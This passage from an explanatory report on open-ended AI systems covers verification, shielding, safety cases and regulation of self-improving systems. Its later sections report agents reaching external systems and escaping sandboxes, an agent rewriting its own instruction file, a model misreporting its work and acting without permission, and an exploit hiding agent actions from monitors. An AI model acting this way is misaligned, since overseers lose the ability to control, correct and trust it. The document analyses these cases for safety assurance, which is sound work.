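If each draw has a 20% chance of success, ten draws contain at least one success 89% of the time. If the checker rejects every failure, the user sees only good answers, whatever the temperature. In the 20-token example, the user could then set the temperature to 2 and discard the 98.4% of texts that contain a mistake. Getting one correct text would take about 62 draws on average, compared with 1.4 at temperature 0.5, but the correct texts would be far more varied.

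The formula assumes that the draws are independent. A model that always solves one problem in five and never solves the others also has a 20% success rate, but ten draws still succeed on only 20% of problems. Karouzos and colleagues found results between these extremes when they compared two lines of Olmo models on programming problems. With one attempt, the first line succeeded 87.7% of the time and the second 81.2%. With 16 attempts, the second did better, finding a correct program for 98.2% of the problems compared with 95.7% for the first. If every attempt by the first line had an independent 87.7% chance of success, 16 failures in a row would practically never happen. Its remaining failures were concentrated on particular problems, where more draws helped little.

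The checker matters more as successes get rarer. Suppose it accepts every good answer and 1% of bad ones. If 20% of the draws are good, about 96% of the accepted answers are good. If only one in 10,000 is good, about 99% of the accepted answers are bad. A person who raises the temperature to find rarer ideas therefore needs a stricter checker.

### FunSearch, AlphaEvolve and later systems

Google DeepMind's FunSearch, published in *Nature* in 2024, combined a language model with an automatic checker to search for mathematical results. One task was to find large *cap sets*, which are sets of points with no three in a line, in a grid with three values in each dimension. FunSearch prompted the model to write programs that build such sets, ran the programs and used the best ones as examples in later prompts. In eight dimensions it found a cap set of 512 points, when the largest known had been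 496. Only one other point in the grid completes a line with any given pair, so a computer can verify the set by checking that this point is absent for each of the 130,816 pairs, and nobody has to trust the language model or understand how it came up with the program.

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, applies the same idea to larger programs. As *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) explains, a person supplies instructions, an initial program and an evaluator that scores programs. AlphaEvolve picks earlier programs from a database, uses language models to modify them, then compiles and scores the results. Only highly ranked, correct programs go back into the database. To keep the database varied, AlphaEvolve can use MAP-Elites, which stores the best design in each cell of a grid.

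The draws are not independent, since each prompt depends on earlier successes. This can help, because a good program may make the next improvement more likely. But an observer can't forecast the next 10,000 draws from the success rate of the first 100. Total evaluation time is easier to bound. Each evaluation has a fixed time budget, as *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) notes, so limiting the number of calls to the language model also limits the total.

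*The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) notes that AlphaEvolve has been used to schedule work in data centres, simplify circuits and multiply matrices. Other developers have built open versions. *CodeEvolve* (2025) describes one that matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine benchmarks.

An evaluator can be exact and still measure the wrong thing, because it tests only what its writer included. A program can therefore pass and be useless or harmful. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts using AlphaEvolve spent many months finding the constraints and scores that would lead it to valid solutions.

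### Without a reliable checker

This method works only for problems that have an evaluator, and no program can check whether a story is moving or a piece of advice is wise. Without one, a substitute is to draw many answers and take the most common. This helps if the model gives the right answer more often than any particular wrong one. For one of the Olmo base models, it raised accuracy on school maths problems by 24%. But on a test about common misconceptions, it made every model that Karouzos and colleagues tested less accurate, because the models' most common answer was often the misconception.

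Another substitute is a second model that predicts how people would rate each answer. Jiang and colleagues collected 25 human judgements for each example and compared them with such models' scores. The two matched less well when people disagreed about answers of similar quality. Open-ended requests, for which variety is most useful, often produce this kind of disagreement.

A scoring model trained on human ratings may have learned the raters' preference for familiar text. If a user generates 1,000 varied stories and keeps the ten with the highest scores, most of the variety may be lost. People can read the stories themselves, but this limits how many it is practical to generate. When a bad answer could injure someone and nobody can recognise it in time, generating more answers only creates more chances of harm.

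## Ceilings and invariants that hold whatever the system discovers

Checking answers one by one gives no protection when nobody can recognise a bad answer in time. The alternative is to limit all outputs in advance, with either a ceiling on what the system can achieve or an invariant that every permitted step preserves.

### The plateau in AdA's training

The novelty of AdA, DeepMind's agent for a simulated 3D world, levelled off after about a month of training, which might suggest that it had reached a ceiling. Hughes and colleagues, several of whom had worked on AdA, infer from this plateau that with ten times as much computing power AdA would "almost certainly" no longer be open-ended for a human observer.

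In *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, Bauer, Baumli and colleagues (2023) created AdA's 25 billion task variants by pairing 50,000 worlds with 500,000 games, all drawn in advance. A world is a layout of terrain and objects, and a game sets a goal and rules. One rule might be that when a yellow sphere comes near a black cube, both vanish and a purple cube appears. The whole task space contains more than 10⁴⁰ tasks, so AdA trained on a tiny sample of it.

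Agents that trained on 25 billion variants did better on new tasks than agents of the same size that trained on 200 million. Larger networks also did better, although progress had slowed at every size by the end of training. This plateau supports a statistical forecast that another month of the same training would add little, but changing the network or the tasks could move it. Bauer and colleagues measured scores on new tasks, not how surprised anyone was, so the claim that novelty fades is Hughes and colleagues' interpretation.

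The rules of the environment set a firmer limit. A trial lasts at most 40 seconds, and the agent earns reward only while it meets its goal. No strategy can earn more reward than one that meets the goal for the whole trial, however large the network or long the training.

### How much an agent needs to know

Zhu and Van Roy prove ceilings on how much useful information an agent can acquire in a *bandit*, a type of environment named after slot machines. In each round, the agent chooses an action and receives a reward, which usually includes random noise. The average reward depends on the action and on a hidden quantity θ that never changes.

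Their measure, the *bit-equivalent*, is the least information about θ that an agent needs to reach an average reward of ρ:

*B*ρ = inf I(θ; *A*), over all ways of choosing an action *A* with average reward at least ρ.

Here I(θ; *A*) is the *mutual information*, which measures how much someone could learn about θ by seeing the agent's action. For example, suppose that one of 1,024 equally likely boxes contains £1. An agent that picks at random needs no information and wins once in 1,024 rounds on average. An agent that always wins needs 10 bits to identify the right box. Winning half the time takes about 4 bits.

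If the number of actions is finite, the bit-equivalent can never exceed the base-2 logarithm of that number, because an action can't contain more information about θ than the number of bits needed to specify the action. The cap is 10 bits for 1,024 actions and about 20 bits for a million, regardless of how long the agent plays or what kind of noise there is. Zhu and Van Roy give an example in which the agent sees each reward to infinite precision. One round then provides infinite information, but the agent still needs no more than 10 bits to choose among 1,024 actions.

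The cap doesn't limit how good or bad an action can be. The best of 1,024 actions could be worth a penny or a billion pounds, and the worst could be a disaster. The cap is also much higher when each action is a long plan. A sequence of 40 choices among 1,024 options has a cap of 400 bits, and a text of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 has a cap of about 1,560 bits.

An infinite number of actions doesn't guarantee unlimited useful learning either. In a *linear* bandit, θ is a list of *d* hidden numbers. The agent also chooses *d* numbers, whose squares may add up to at most 1. Its average reward is the sum of the products of the two lists. If the noise follows a bell curve, the information that any agent can gather in *T* rounds grows no faster than *d* log *T*. When the hidden numbers are uncorrelated and vary as much as the noise, the bound is

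(*d*/2) ln(1 + *T*) + 1/2

in *nats*, a unit equal to about 1.44 bits. For ten hidden numbers, this is 51 bits after 1,000 rounds and 100 bits after a million. Progress slows because the agent keeps measuring the same ten numbers, and each extra decimal place takes about 100 times as many observations.

Zhu and Van Roy also consider infinitely many boxes with unrelated contents. After *T* rounds the agent has opened at most *T* of them, so identifying the best one opened takes at most log₂ *T* bits. None of these environments is open-ended by their definition, which requires useful information to grow in proportion to time.

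### The insatiable bandit

Their example of an open-ended environment, the *insatiable linear bandit*, works like an endless row of switches. Each switch has a hidden value drawn from a bell curve with mean −1 and standard deviation 1. Each round, the agent turns on any finite number of switches and receives the sum of their values plus noise. About 16% of switches have a positive value. The agent can increase its reward by finding these and leaving them on, and there are always more to test.

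Thompson sampling, a common learning method, fails here. It draws a plausible set of hidden values, given the evidence so far, and acts as if they were correct. It would therefore turn on about 16% of the untested switches, which have an average value of −1. With 1,000 untested switches, it would lose about 159 per round, and with an endless row it couldn't make a valid choice. Zhu and Van Roy's version works in stages, each twice as long as the last, and considers only a limited number of switches in each. They prove that its useful information grows in proportion to time.

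They also prove that no agent's expected reward can grow faster than in proportion to the number of rounds. Because each round gives the agent only one number, after *t* rounds no agent can expect a reward above *t* in the next one. This ceiling applies to every possible algorithm, including those nobody has invented yet.

An observer who knows the bell curve but not the values can predict, with a probability of about 95%, that between 136 and 181 of the first 1,000 switches will be worth turning on. The observer can also predict that an agent that has learned all 1,000 values will earn about 83 per round on average. The agent's progress is therefore predictable, but the observer can't say which switches it will leave on without learning the values too.

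The theorems are much less useful for forecasting the speed of a particular algorithm. The constants in the proofs of the upper and lower limits differ by a factor of millions, because the proofs only need to show that growth is proportional. The forecasts about switches also depend on knowing the bell curve, and nobody has an equivalent description of the undiscovered drugs or software vulnerabilities that a real system might find. The theorems also cover only environments that the agent's actions don't change.

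An environment can have a maximum reward and still be open-ended. Zhu and Van Roy convert the total value of the switches into a reward between 0 and 1, and show that an average reward of 0.9 requires at least 4.6 bits, 0.999 at least 17.9 bits and 0.999999 at least 37.9 bits. An operator can be certain that the reward will never exceed 1, even though the agent never runs out of useful things to learn. A reward close to the maximum is therefore poor evidence that a system has stopped learning.

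### Limits from memory and computing power

An agent whose choices depend only on *b* bits of memory can't use more than *b* bits of information about its environment. Zhu and Van Roy prove that each unit of average reward in the insatiable bandit requires at least 2 nats of information, or about 2.9 bits, so an agent with 1,000 bits of memory can't average more than about 347 units of reward per round, however long it trains.

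This calculation needs a conversion rate between information and reward, which nobody knows for most real tasks. A limit on computing power has the same problem, because it rules out a capability only if someone has proved that the capability needs more steps than the limit allows. For example, any program that sorts lists by comparing pairs of items needs at least 8,530 comparisons for some lists of 1,000 items, so a program limited to 8,000 comparisons will fail on some of them. Nobody has proved a comparable minimum for designing a drug or breaking into a network.

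Past results don't establish a ceiling on what a system can achieve with a given amount of computing power, because better methods achieve more with the same amount. Bauer and colleagues trained a network and then trained an identical new one that began by imitating it, a technique called *distillation*. The second network scored much higher after the same total experience, even counting the first network's training. The researchers also found that choosing tasks at the edge of the agent's ability used computing power more efficiently than choosing tasks at random. A ceiling estimated from the less efficient methods would have been too low.

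A limit on training doesn't prevent a system from improving afterwards. The Darwin Gödel Machine, for example, improved without any further training of its language model. Some discoveries also take a lot of computation to find but very little to use. Anyone can copy FunSearch's 512-point cap set without repeating the search.

Caps on computing power limit the pace of discovery more reliably. If each experiment takes at least an hour on one machine, 100 machines can run at most 876,000 experiments a year. This limits how fast results can arrive, but any one of them could still be dangerous.

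### Invariants and shielding

A proof by induction can provide a guarantee without anyone having to estimate the system's capabilities or predict its choices, because the proof covers every choice the system might make.

*Shielding* applies this to reinforcement learning. A monitor checks each of the agent's actions before it reaches the environment. If an action would take the system out of a set of states that the designers have proved safe, the monitor replaces it with one that keeps the system in that set.

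Suppose a robot is driving towards a line it must not cross. At each tick it can raise its speed by one metre per tick, lower it by one or keep it, and then it moves at the new speed. If its speed is *v* and it brakes as hard as possible, it travels (*v* − 1) + (*v* − 2) + … + 1 = *v*(*v* − 1)/2 metres before stopping. A state is safe if the robot has at least that much room. If the robot is 10 metres from the line at a speed of 4, it has three options.

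| New speed | Distance left after the move | Distance needed to stop | Shield's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 m | 10 m | Blocks it |
| 4 | 6 m | 6 m | Allows it |
| 3 | 7 m | 3 m | Allows it |

Braking from any safe state leads to another safe state, so the shield always has a safe action available. The robot therefore never crosses the line, whatever action its learning algorithm selects.

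Designers have to find a set of states in which a safe action always remains available, and this is often the difficult part. A monitor that blocked only actions that would immediately cross the line would let a robot 6 metres from it keep a speed of 4. The robot would then be 2 metres from the line and unable to go slower than 3 on the next tick, so it would cross.

A shield like this could meet Ecoffet and colleagues' challenge of running novelty search without ever trying a policy that crashes into a wall. But the guarantee depends on the model of the brakes and on accurate measurements of speed and position. On ice, the robot would need more room to stop than the formula allows, so the shield could run out of safe actions.

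### Proof and testing in systems that rewrite themselves

The robot can't alter its shield, but a system that edits its own code might be able to. Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine deals with this by requiring proof that each rewrite will be beneficial before making it. Zhang and colleagues argue that this is impractical because such proofs are impossible for AI systems without restrictive assumptions. For example, a new testing tool might help one coding agent and confuse another, depending on the task and how the underlying model was trained.

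Their Darwin Gödel Machine therefore tests new versions instead. Each one tries ten tasks, and the more promising versions move on to larger tests. Besides improving on SWE-bench Verified, the system raised its score on Polyglot, a set of tasks in several programming languages, from 14.2% to 30.7%. It did better than both a variant in which the original agent wrote all the modifications and one that kept no archive and always built on the latest version.

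These tests are good evidence of coding ability, but they can't show that something will never happen. Suppose each change has a 1% chance of breaking a safety limit that no test covers. After 80 changes, the chance that the limit still holds is about 45%. If every change came with a sound proof that it preserved the limit, the limit would hold after any number of changes, provided the proofs' assumptions were true.

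Designers could test whether a change is useful and prove that it preserves a step limit. Proving that a change will improve an agent may be hopeless, but proving that it leaves the limit alone could be easy if the limit is in a file the agent doesn't have permission to edit. The Darwin Gödel Machine has a partial version of this, because its agents can't modify the program that maintains the archive and chooses parents. Zhang and colleagues also ran their experiments in *sandboxes*, closed environments that restrict what a program can reach. For future work, they suggest letting the system modify its own exploration process, which would remove one of these fixed parts.

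*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, describes Gödel Agent, which changes its own program while running, and Live-SWE-Agent, which improves its tools while repairing software. Limits on programs like these have to be somewhere the programs can't reach, such as the operating system or the hardware. The survey also covers the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search with a measure of how productive a whole *clade* is, meaning an agent and all its descendants. This measure may help find better agents, but it doesn't guarantee safety.

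### Guaranteed Safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose extending this kind of reasoning to AI systems in general. Their approach has three parts:

- A *world model* describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect the world.
- A *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable.
- A *verifier* proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or calculates a limit on the probability that it doesn't.

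In the robot example, the world model is the rule for moving and braking, the specification is that the robot must not cross the line, and the verifier checks the induction. The approach doesn't require anyone to understand how the AI system works inside. Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest accounting for unpredictable people by having the world model allow a set of possible human behaviours. The proof then has to hold for each of them.

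They acknowledge that the specification is hard to write. To guarantee that a chatbot never gives harmful advice, someone would need a definition of harm and a world model detailed enough to predict what happens when people follow the advice. A simpler measure of harm might work until a system optimises against it and finds harmful advice that the measure rates as safe.

Some specifications are much easier to write. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest computers that nobody can log in to without the right credentials, and AI chips that stop working after a set time, which could make a cap on computing power an invariant of the hardware. They also suggest a DNA synthesiser that provably can't make certain pathogens. That would be valuable, but a list of known pathogens would not cover a new one designed by an open-ended system.

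The world model may also be wrong, since the world may be too complex to model accurately. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a guarantee can include uncertainty about the model. If the model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step, a policy that provably meets the specification for *n* steps should meet it in reality with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε at one in 1,000, this bound is about 90% after 100 steps, 37% after 1,000 and less than one in 20,000 after 10,000. For any fixed ε above zero, the bound falls toward zero as the number of steps grows, which is a serious problem for a system meant to run indefinitely.

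They also argue that an AI able to carry out complicated, dangerous plans reliably would show that accurate world models are possible. This is a weaker reply because an attacker needs only one plan that works, while a safety proof has to cover every plan. Their other reply is that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. This is true, but the assumptions can still be wrong.

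Open-ended systems are especially likely to break these assumptions. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that powerful AI is likely to create unprecedented situations, so designers should expect conditions to change. The hide-and-seek agents showed this on a small scale. The seekers learned to ride on boxes, so any proof that hiders were safe behind their walls would have failed if it assumed that seekers could move only along the ground.

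One remedy is to monitor the assumptions while the system runs. In Dalrymple and colleagues' example of a self-driving car, monitors check whether conditions still match the world model. If they don't, a backup system takes over and keeps to a smaller set of safety rules. This helps only if the monitors detect the mismatch early enough and the backup's assumptions still hold.

Producing the proofs takes a lot of specialist work, which Dalrymple and colleagues hope AI will take over. People wouldn't need to understand the proofs, because a checking program of a few hundred lines could verify them. The Lean proofs in OpenAI's 2026 mathematics collection suggest that this hope is becoming more realistic, but they concern mathematical statements, so they provide no evidence that anyone can write a good world model or a good definition of harm.

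A correct proof about software can fail to protect a system if something outside the proof changes the hardware. Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting the physical properties of their components. They describe a proposal by Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro to build systems from simple parts that detect tampering and come with proofs based on physics. An AI system could still defeat the guarantee by finding a new physical attack that the proofs did not allow for.

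### What a guarantee costs

Guarantees can rule out useful discoveries as well as harmful ones. The insatiable bandit is a simple case where the loss can be calculated. If an operator limits the agent to the first 100 switches, Zhu and Van Roy's results imply that it will never need more than 100 bits to reach any reward available to it, and that its average reward can't exceed about 8.3 per round. The agent gives up any improvement beyond that.

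Suppose instead that every tenth switch is dangerous and that the operator, knowing this, blocks only those. The remaining switches still form an endless row with the same distribution of values, so the agent can learn as quickly as before. Unlike a guarantee that limits total activity, which ends open-ended learning, a guarantee that excludes one kind of action may not slow learning at all.

Real discoveries are seldom interchangeable. A rule that stopped a system from designing anything resembling a dangerous virus might also stop it from designing a vaccine. Such a rule would block fewer useful discoveries if designers could describe the harmful cases precisely, but this is difficult for the same reasons that safety specifications are hard to write.

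Uncertainty can rule out more safe options. At 28 metres from the line, the robot's shield allows a speed of 8. If the designers were unsure about the brakes and required twice the stopping distance, the limit would fall to 5. Speeds of 6, 7 and 8 might have been safe, and better measurements of the brakes could make them available again. But no measurement can remove the restriction that follows from Rice's theorem, because any checker that never approves an unsafe program must reject some safe ones.

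How much a rule restricts discovery also depends on whether it concerns safety or usefulness. The Darwin Gödel Machine did worse without its archive of earlier agents, some of which had low scores but led to better ones. A rule that admitted only immediate improvements would have discarded these low-scoring agents, while a rule that required only proof that the safety limit still held would have kept any that preserved it.

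Dalrymple and colleagues mention very cautious specifications, such as requiring that an AI have no incentive to influence the outside world or learn anything about it. Such an AI would have no reason to run experiments, which would rule out most scientific discoveries. They also describe an AI that interacts only with a proof checker and can only add to a library of proven facts. It could keep finding new theorems forever, but it could not make any discovery that needs an experiment. Even this system could cause harm through the people who read its results. For example, someone could use a fast method for factoring large numbers to break much of the encryption that protects bank transactions.

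## Whether open-ended systems can meet assurance requirements

A designer who has proved that a system will respect some limit still has to persuade a regulator or customer that it is safe enough to use. Engineers call the evidence and argument for this *assurance*. In industries such as aviation and nuclear power, companies often present it as a *safety case*. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) gives a similar definition, also limited to a particular way of deploying the system. Neither definition requires developers to predict everything the system will do or prove that it can never cause harm.

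### How novelty strains a safety case

A safety case usually needs a stated use, a list of foreseeable hazards, evidence that the remaining risk is acceptable, and control over later changes.

Stating a system's use is easy when it searches for one kind of thing, as FunSearch did when it looked for large cap sets. It is harder when the system is meant to find things that nobody has a use for yet. The operator can still state what the search may do, such as run programs in an interpreter on one machine for a month, but each product needs its own statement of use, which nobody can write until the product exists.

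Sheth and colleagues argue that an open-ended system's failures are hard to list in advance, because the system keeps producing things that go beyond its original design. Seekers riding on boxes in the hide-and-seek games is an example. But developers can list a harm without knowing how it will come about. They could have listed "a seeker gets into the shelter" from the first day and watched for it, though they would still have had no good estimate of how likely it was.

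Evidence is harder to collect when nobody can repeat what happened. Investigators often test an explanation by changing one thing and running the system again. Sheth and colleagues point out that in an open-ended system a small change can cause many others, so it is difficult to attribute the new result to one cause. They also expect investigators to struggle to recreate the system's earlier states and the feedback it received. This is a problem for an agent that browsed the web last month, because the web has changed since, but much less so for a closed program such as the soup, which anyone with the seed can replay exactly. An operator who expects to investigate accidents can save the random numbers and record every outside input.

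Evidence can be incomplete even for a model that has stopped changing. Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* describes a November 2026 paper in which Anthropic argued that single-prompt tests may not reveal how a model behaves in real use. A model might refuse a harmful request at first, then comply after the user gradually changes the context.

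Sheth and colleagues also report a failure to control later changes. An OpenClaw agent scheduled a nightly job that added new instructions to the file governing its behaviour, and people noticed the resulting drift only two weeks later. An assessment made on the agent's first day would not have covered the new instructions. An operator could prevent such changes by making the file read-only, but users can also install "Self-Evolve" add-ons, which let the agent rewrite its settings, prompts and memory without asking them.

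### Certificates that expire

Sheth and colleagues express the problem of later changes as a formula. Let *h*(*A*) be the harm that artifact *A* does, and let *M*ₜ be what the observer knows at time *t*. The observer's estimate of the risk from *A* is the expected harm:

*R*ₜ(*A*) = E[*h*(*A*) | *M*ₜ].

An artifact is acceptably safe if this is no greater than a threshold ε. Certification fails over time if there are two later times, *t*′ and then *t*\*, such that

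*R*ₜ(*A* at *t*′) ≤ ε and *R*ₜ(*A* at *t*\*) > ε.

For example, suppose the threshold is an expected cost of £100 per artifact. The observer estimates the risk from today's artifacts at £10 and expects it to double every month. The risk will be £80 after three months and £160 after four, so a certificate issued today should run for three months.

The formula describes a possible failure but does not prove that it must occur, because the definition of open-endedness places no condition on *h*. For example, a certificate that the interpreter's programs will not use a network never expires. Showing that a particular certificate will expire requires evidence that harm becomes more likely as the artifacts become less familiar.

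It is also normal for assurance to expire. A car with good brakes today may be dangerous in ten years, so many countries require regular inspections. Inspectors know how brakes wear out, so they can decide fairly easily how often to check them. Inspectors of an open-ended system have to choose an interval without knowing how the system will change.

Both estimates in the formula come from the same observer at the same time, so this observer already expects the later artifact to be too risky and can put an end date on the certificate. A worse failure occurs when the observer expects every future artifact to be acceptable and later finds out otherwise. The estimate of how rarely Lenski's original bacteria evolved citrate use failed this way, because there was no apparent reason to give it an end date. The formula doesn't cover this case, but Sheth and colleagues' general warning about evidence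 from earlier stages does.

Renewing certification can help, because an observer who keeps watching a learnable system gets better at predicting its later artifacts. Suppose inspectors certify the random walk for 100 steps at a time and, before each renewal, check every position within 19 steps of the walker. The chance that the walker ends each period at a checked position then stays at about 94%, whereas it would fall over time if they checked only once. This works only if they can check new positions as fast as the walker reaches them.

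Limiting the expected cost of each artifact doesn't limit the total. A system that produces 1,000 artifacts a day, each with an expected cost of £100, has an expected cost of £36.5 million a year. A certificate therefore needs to specify how many artifacts it covers as well as how long it lasts.

### How regulators treat systems that keep learning

Regulators have already had to decide how to handle products that change after approval. A manufacturer that significantly changes a medical device normally has to submit a new application to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The alternative is a *predetermined change control plan*. The FDA's current guidance on these plans for AI is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). According to Vecchione's *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*, the plan should describe the intended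 modifications, explain how the manufacturer will develop, validate and introduce them, and assess their effects. Mondaq's *FDA issues guidance on AI for medical devices* adds that once the FDA has authorised the plan, the changes it covers need no further application, though other changes may still need one.

Suppose a program looks for tumours in lung scans. Its manufacturer might plan to retrain it on images from new scanners, and to release a new version only if it misses no more tumours than the old one on a set of test scans. When the FDA authorises this plan, the new version doesn't exist and nobody can predict its millions of parameters. The FDA approves the procedure and the test that the new version must pass. The law firm Ropes & Gray, in *FDA finalizes guidance on predetermined change control plans* (2024), thinks such plans may be particularly useful for devices designed to evolve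 over time. A plan may include automatic software changes, so a device can learn while in use, but the device must keep to its intended use.

The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, has a similar provision for systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants. Once the rules for these systems apply, a *substantial modification* will require a new assessment. For systems that continue to learn after going into use, however, Article 43 does not count changes to the system and its performance as substantial if the provider determined them in advance and documented them for the first assessment. Article 15 also requires measures to reduce the risk that a system's biased outputs will influence its later learning.

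The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's 2024 concept paper on machine learning covers only models that learn offline and are frozen when the agency approves them, so they don't learn in flight. A developer can still use flight data to train a new version on the ground.

The American and European rules for devices and high-risk systems allow a system to keep learning in use, provided its changes stay within a range described beforehand. The aviation guidance doesn't cover learning in use. None of them requires an exact forecast, but an open-ended system's most valuable changes may be of a kind that nobody described. If a program for detecting lung disease learned to detect heart disease, that change would fall outside the described range, and the manufacturer would have to apply again. This would delay the new use, but it could still be approved.

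Frequent updates also make assurance harder. Suppose that a harmful update has a 5% chance of passing the acceptance test. If a manufacturer tries two harmful updates, the chance that at least one passes is about 10%. If an automated search tries 20, the chance is 64%. A test that is good enough for occasional updates may therefore be too weak for a system that generates them continually. If the search also learns from its test results, it may find updates that pass because they exploit flaws in the test.

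### Safety cases for training runs

AI companies have begun to apply assurance when training large models as well as when releasing them. A language model that stops learning before release is at most weakly open-ended, but a model in training keeps changing, so its developer has to decide whether to continue before knowing what the model will become. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework* reports that in 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic found that their agents had reached external systems during tests.

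OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* bars the release of a model that reaches a "High" level of dangerous capability until the company has sufficiently reduced the risks. At the "Critical" level, it also requires safeguards during development, whether or not the company plans a release. In August 2026, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models intended for release. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the company kept its largest planned run on hold for longer while it collected more evidence of alignment from smaller ones. That evidence is useful if the large run behaves in the same way, but sudden changes in capability make that doubtful.

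On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* went further and called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement-learning run continues. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star", and accepts that they will be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because new complexity emerges at each level of capability. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* lists some of the proposed measures:

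- Developers should avoid rewarding models for cheating on their tasks, and should track whether models recognise that they are being tested.
- The automatic graders should not see a model's step-by-step reasoning, so that training doesn't teach the model to hide it.
- Developers should attack their own sandboxes using partly trained versions of the model.
- They should store records of what agents did in a form that nobody can alter, and a monitoring system should be able to pause a run automatically.

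The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of the finished model inside or outside the company. They are mostly controls on the training process and can be applied without knowing which abilities the model will acquire. A full safety case would also need an argument that the controls are strong enough for the model, and that argument would depend on the model's abilities.

OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. According to a Wall Street Journal interview that Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the model was less honest with users than GPT-6 Astra about what it had and hadn't done. It was also more likely to go ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when this might be unsafe. The case shows that safety evidence doesn't automatically carry over from one version of a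 model to the next, and that testing before release can catch such problems. But the tests looked for known faults, so they provide little evidence about faults that nobody had thought to test for.

OpenAI paused training of its most capable models in September. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that training resumed on 1 October after the company cut off internet access. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra followed on 17 November. The next day, OpenAI said in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it had introduced safety cases and that a model needs a safety review before moving from research to internal use, and another before moving to public use. Its own Safety Advisory Group may review these decisions, with oversight from a board committee. In October,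 Britain's AI Security Institute said in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that progress had outpaced several ways of managing risk, especially as risks now emerge during development, but that it was not seeking to impose requirements on developers.

In December, OpenAI proposed common standards under which companies would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before a model crossed a set level of capability. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that the levels would be based mainly on *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts text, together with other evaluations. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and does not capture gains from step-by-step reasoning.

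Perplexity would be an especially poor trigger for a system like the Darwin Gödel Machine. Its language model stayed frozen while its agents improved, so the model's perplexity did not change. The other evaluations would have to detect the improvement.

### Three views of compatibility

One view is that open-endedness and assurance are incompatible. On this view, assurance extends confidence from what people have tested to what they will use, but an open-ended system is meant to go beyond what people have tested. A limit strict enough to cover everything the system might produce would also stop it from producing much of value. Yampolskiy similarly claims that unpredictability rules out perfectly safe AI.

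Assurance requires acceptable risk in a stated use, which is much less demanding than perfect safety. Regulators license laboratories that handle dangerous viruses based on the building, the equipment, staff training and what may leave, without requiring scientists to predict what they will discover. An operator can make the same kind of case for a program in an interpreter, using a step limit or a shield. The claim that open-ended systems cannot meet assurance requirements is much stronger for harms that come from knowledge itself, because a laboratory's airlocks do not stop anyone from publishing a dangerous result.

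A second view is that open-ended systems can meet assurance requirements if the discovery process stays in a sandbox and people assess each product separately before use. Drug companies work in roughly this way. They can screen huge numbers of compounds in a laboratory but have to test each proposed medicine in its own trials. A product that no longer changes and has a definite use can have an ordinary safety case. Even the aviation agency's requirement for frozen models would not rule out a model designed by an open-ended search.

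This arrangement fails if the system escapes the sandbox. OpenAI concluded from its July incident that developers shouldn't rely on sandboxing alone to contain highly capable models. When it had teams of agents try to break out of its restricted environments, they found previously unknown flaws, including one in a widely used data-compression tool. OpenAI fixed these flaws, but such a test can't show that none are left.

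Even with a perfect sandbox, assessors would face the harder problem of recognising dangerous products. Suppose that a system produces a million designs, one in 10,000 is dangerous, and assessors catch 99% of the dangerous ones. On average, one dangerous design still gets through. Assessors will do much worse if they have no test for the kind of danger involved. Reading a product also lets information out of the sandbox, because an assessor who reads instructions for a new poison has learned how to make it.

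Assessment also takes time. Sheth and colleagues claim that improving any two of speed, novelty and safety necessarily makes the third worse. This isn't always true, since blocking one kind of switch in the insatiable bandit caused the agent no loss, but it fits this arrangement well. If an assessment takes a week of a specialist's time, a system that produces 1,000 designs a week needs 1,000 specialists, or most of its designs will wait or go unused.

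A third view is that operators can release the system gradually and monitor it. Sheth and colleagues favour continuous evaluation, and OpenAI's November account combines monitoring with staged release. Staging limits the damage from harms that occur at a steady rate. If 3,000 uses produce no failures, the failure rate is probably below 1 in 1,000. An operator who then allows 30,000 uses can expect no more than about 30 failures at that rate, and may stop much earlier. However, the estimate assumes that the system stays the same between stages. If it keeps learning, the first stage is evidence about an earlier version.

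Monitoring is supposed to fill this gap. OpenAI's monitors check a model's internal activity at every token and pass suspicious cases to automated investigators. According to Help Net Security, the company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern surfacing. For likely breaches of critical security limits, staff should then pause the activity if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing power that the monitored work uses. This overhead is modest, but an agent can do a great deal in an hour, and the monitors must first detect the problem. In a pilot review, METR and another evaluator, Redwood Research, found an exploit that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. OpenAI says it has since patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but the two evaluators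 have not verified this.

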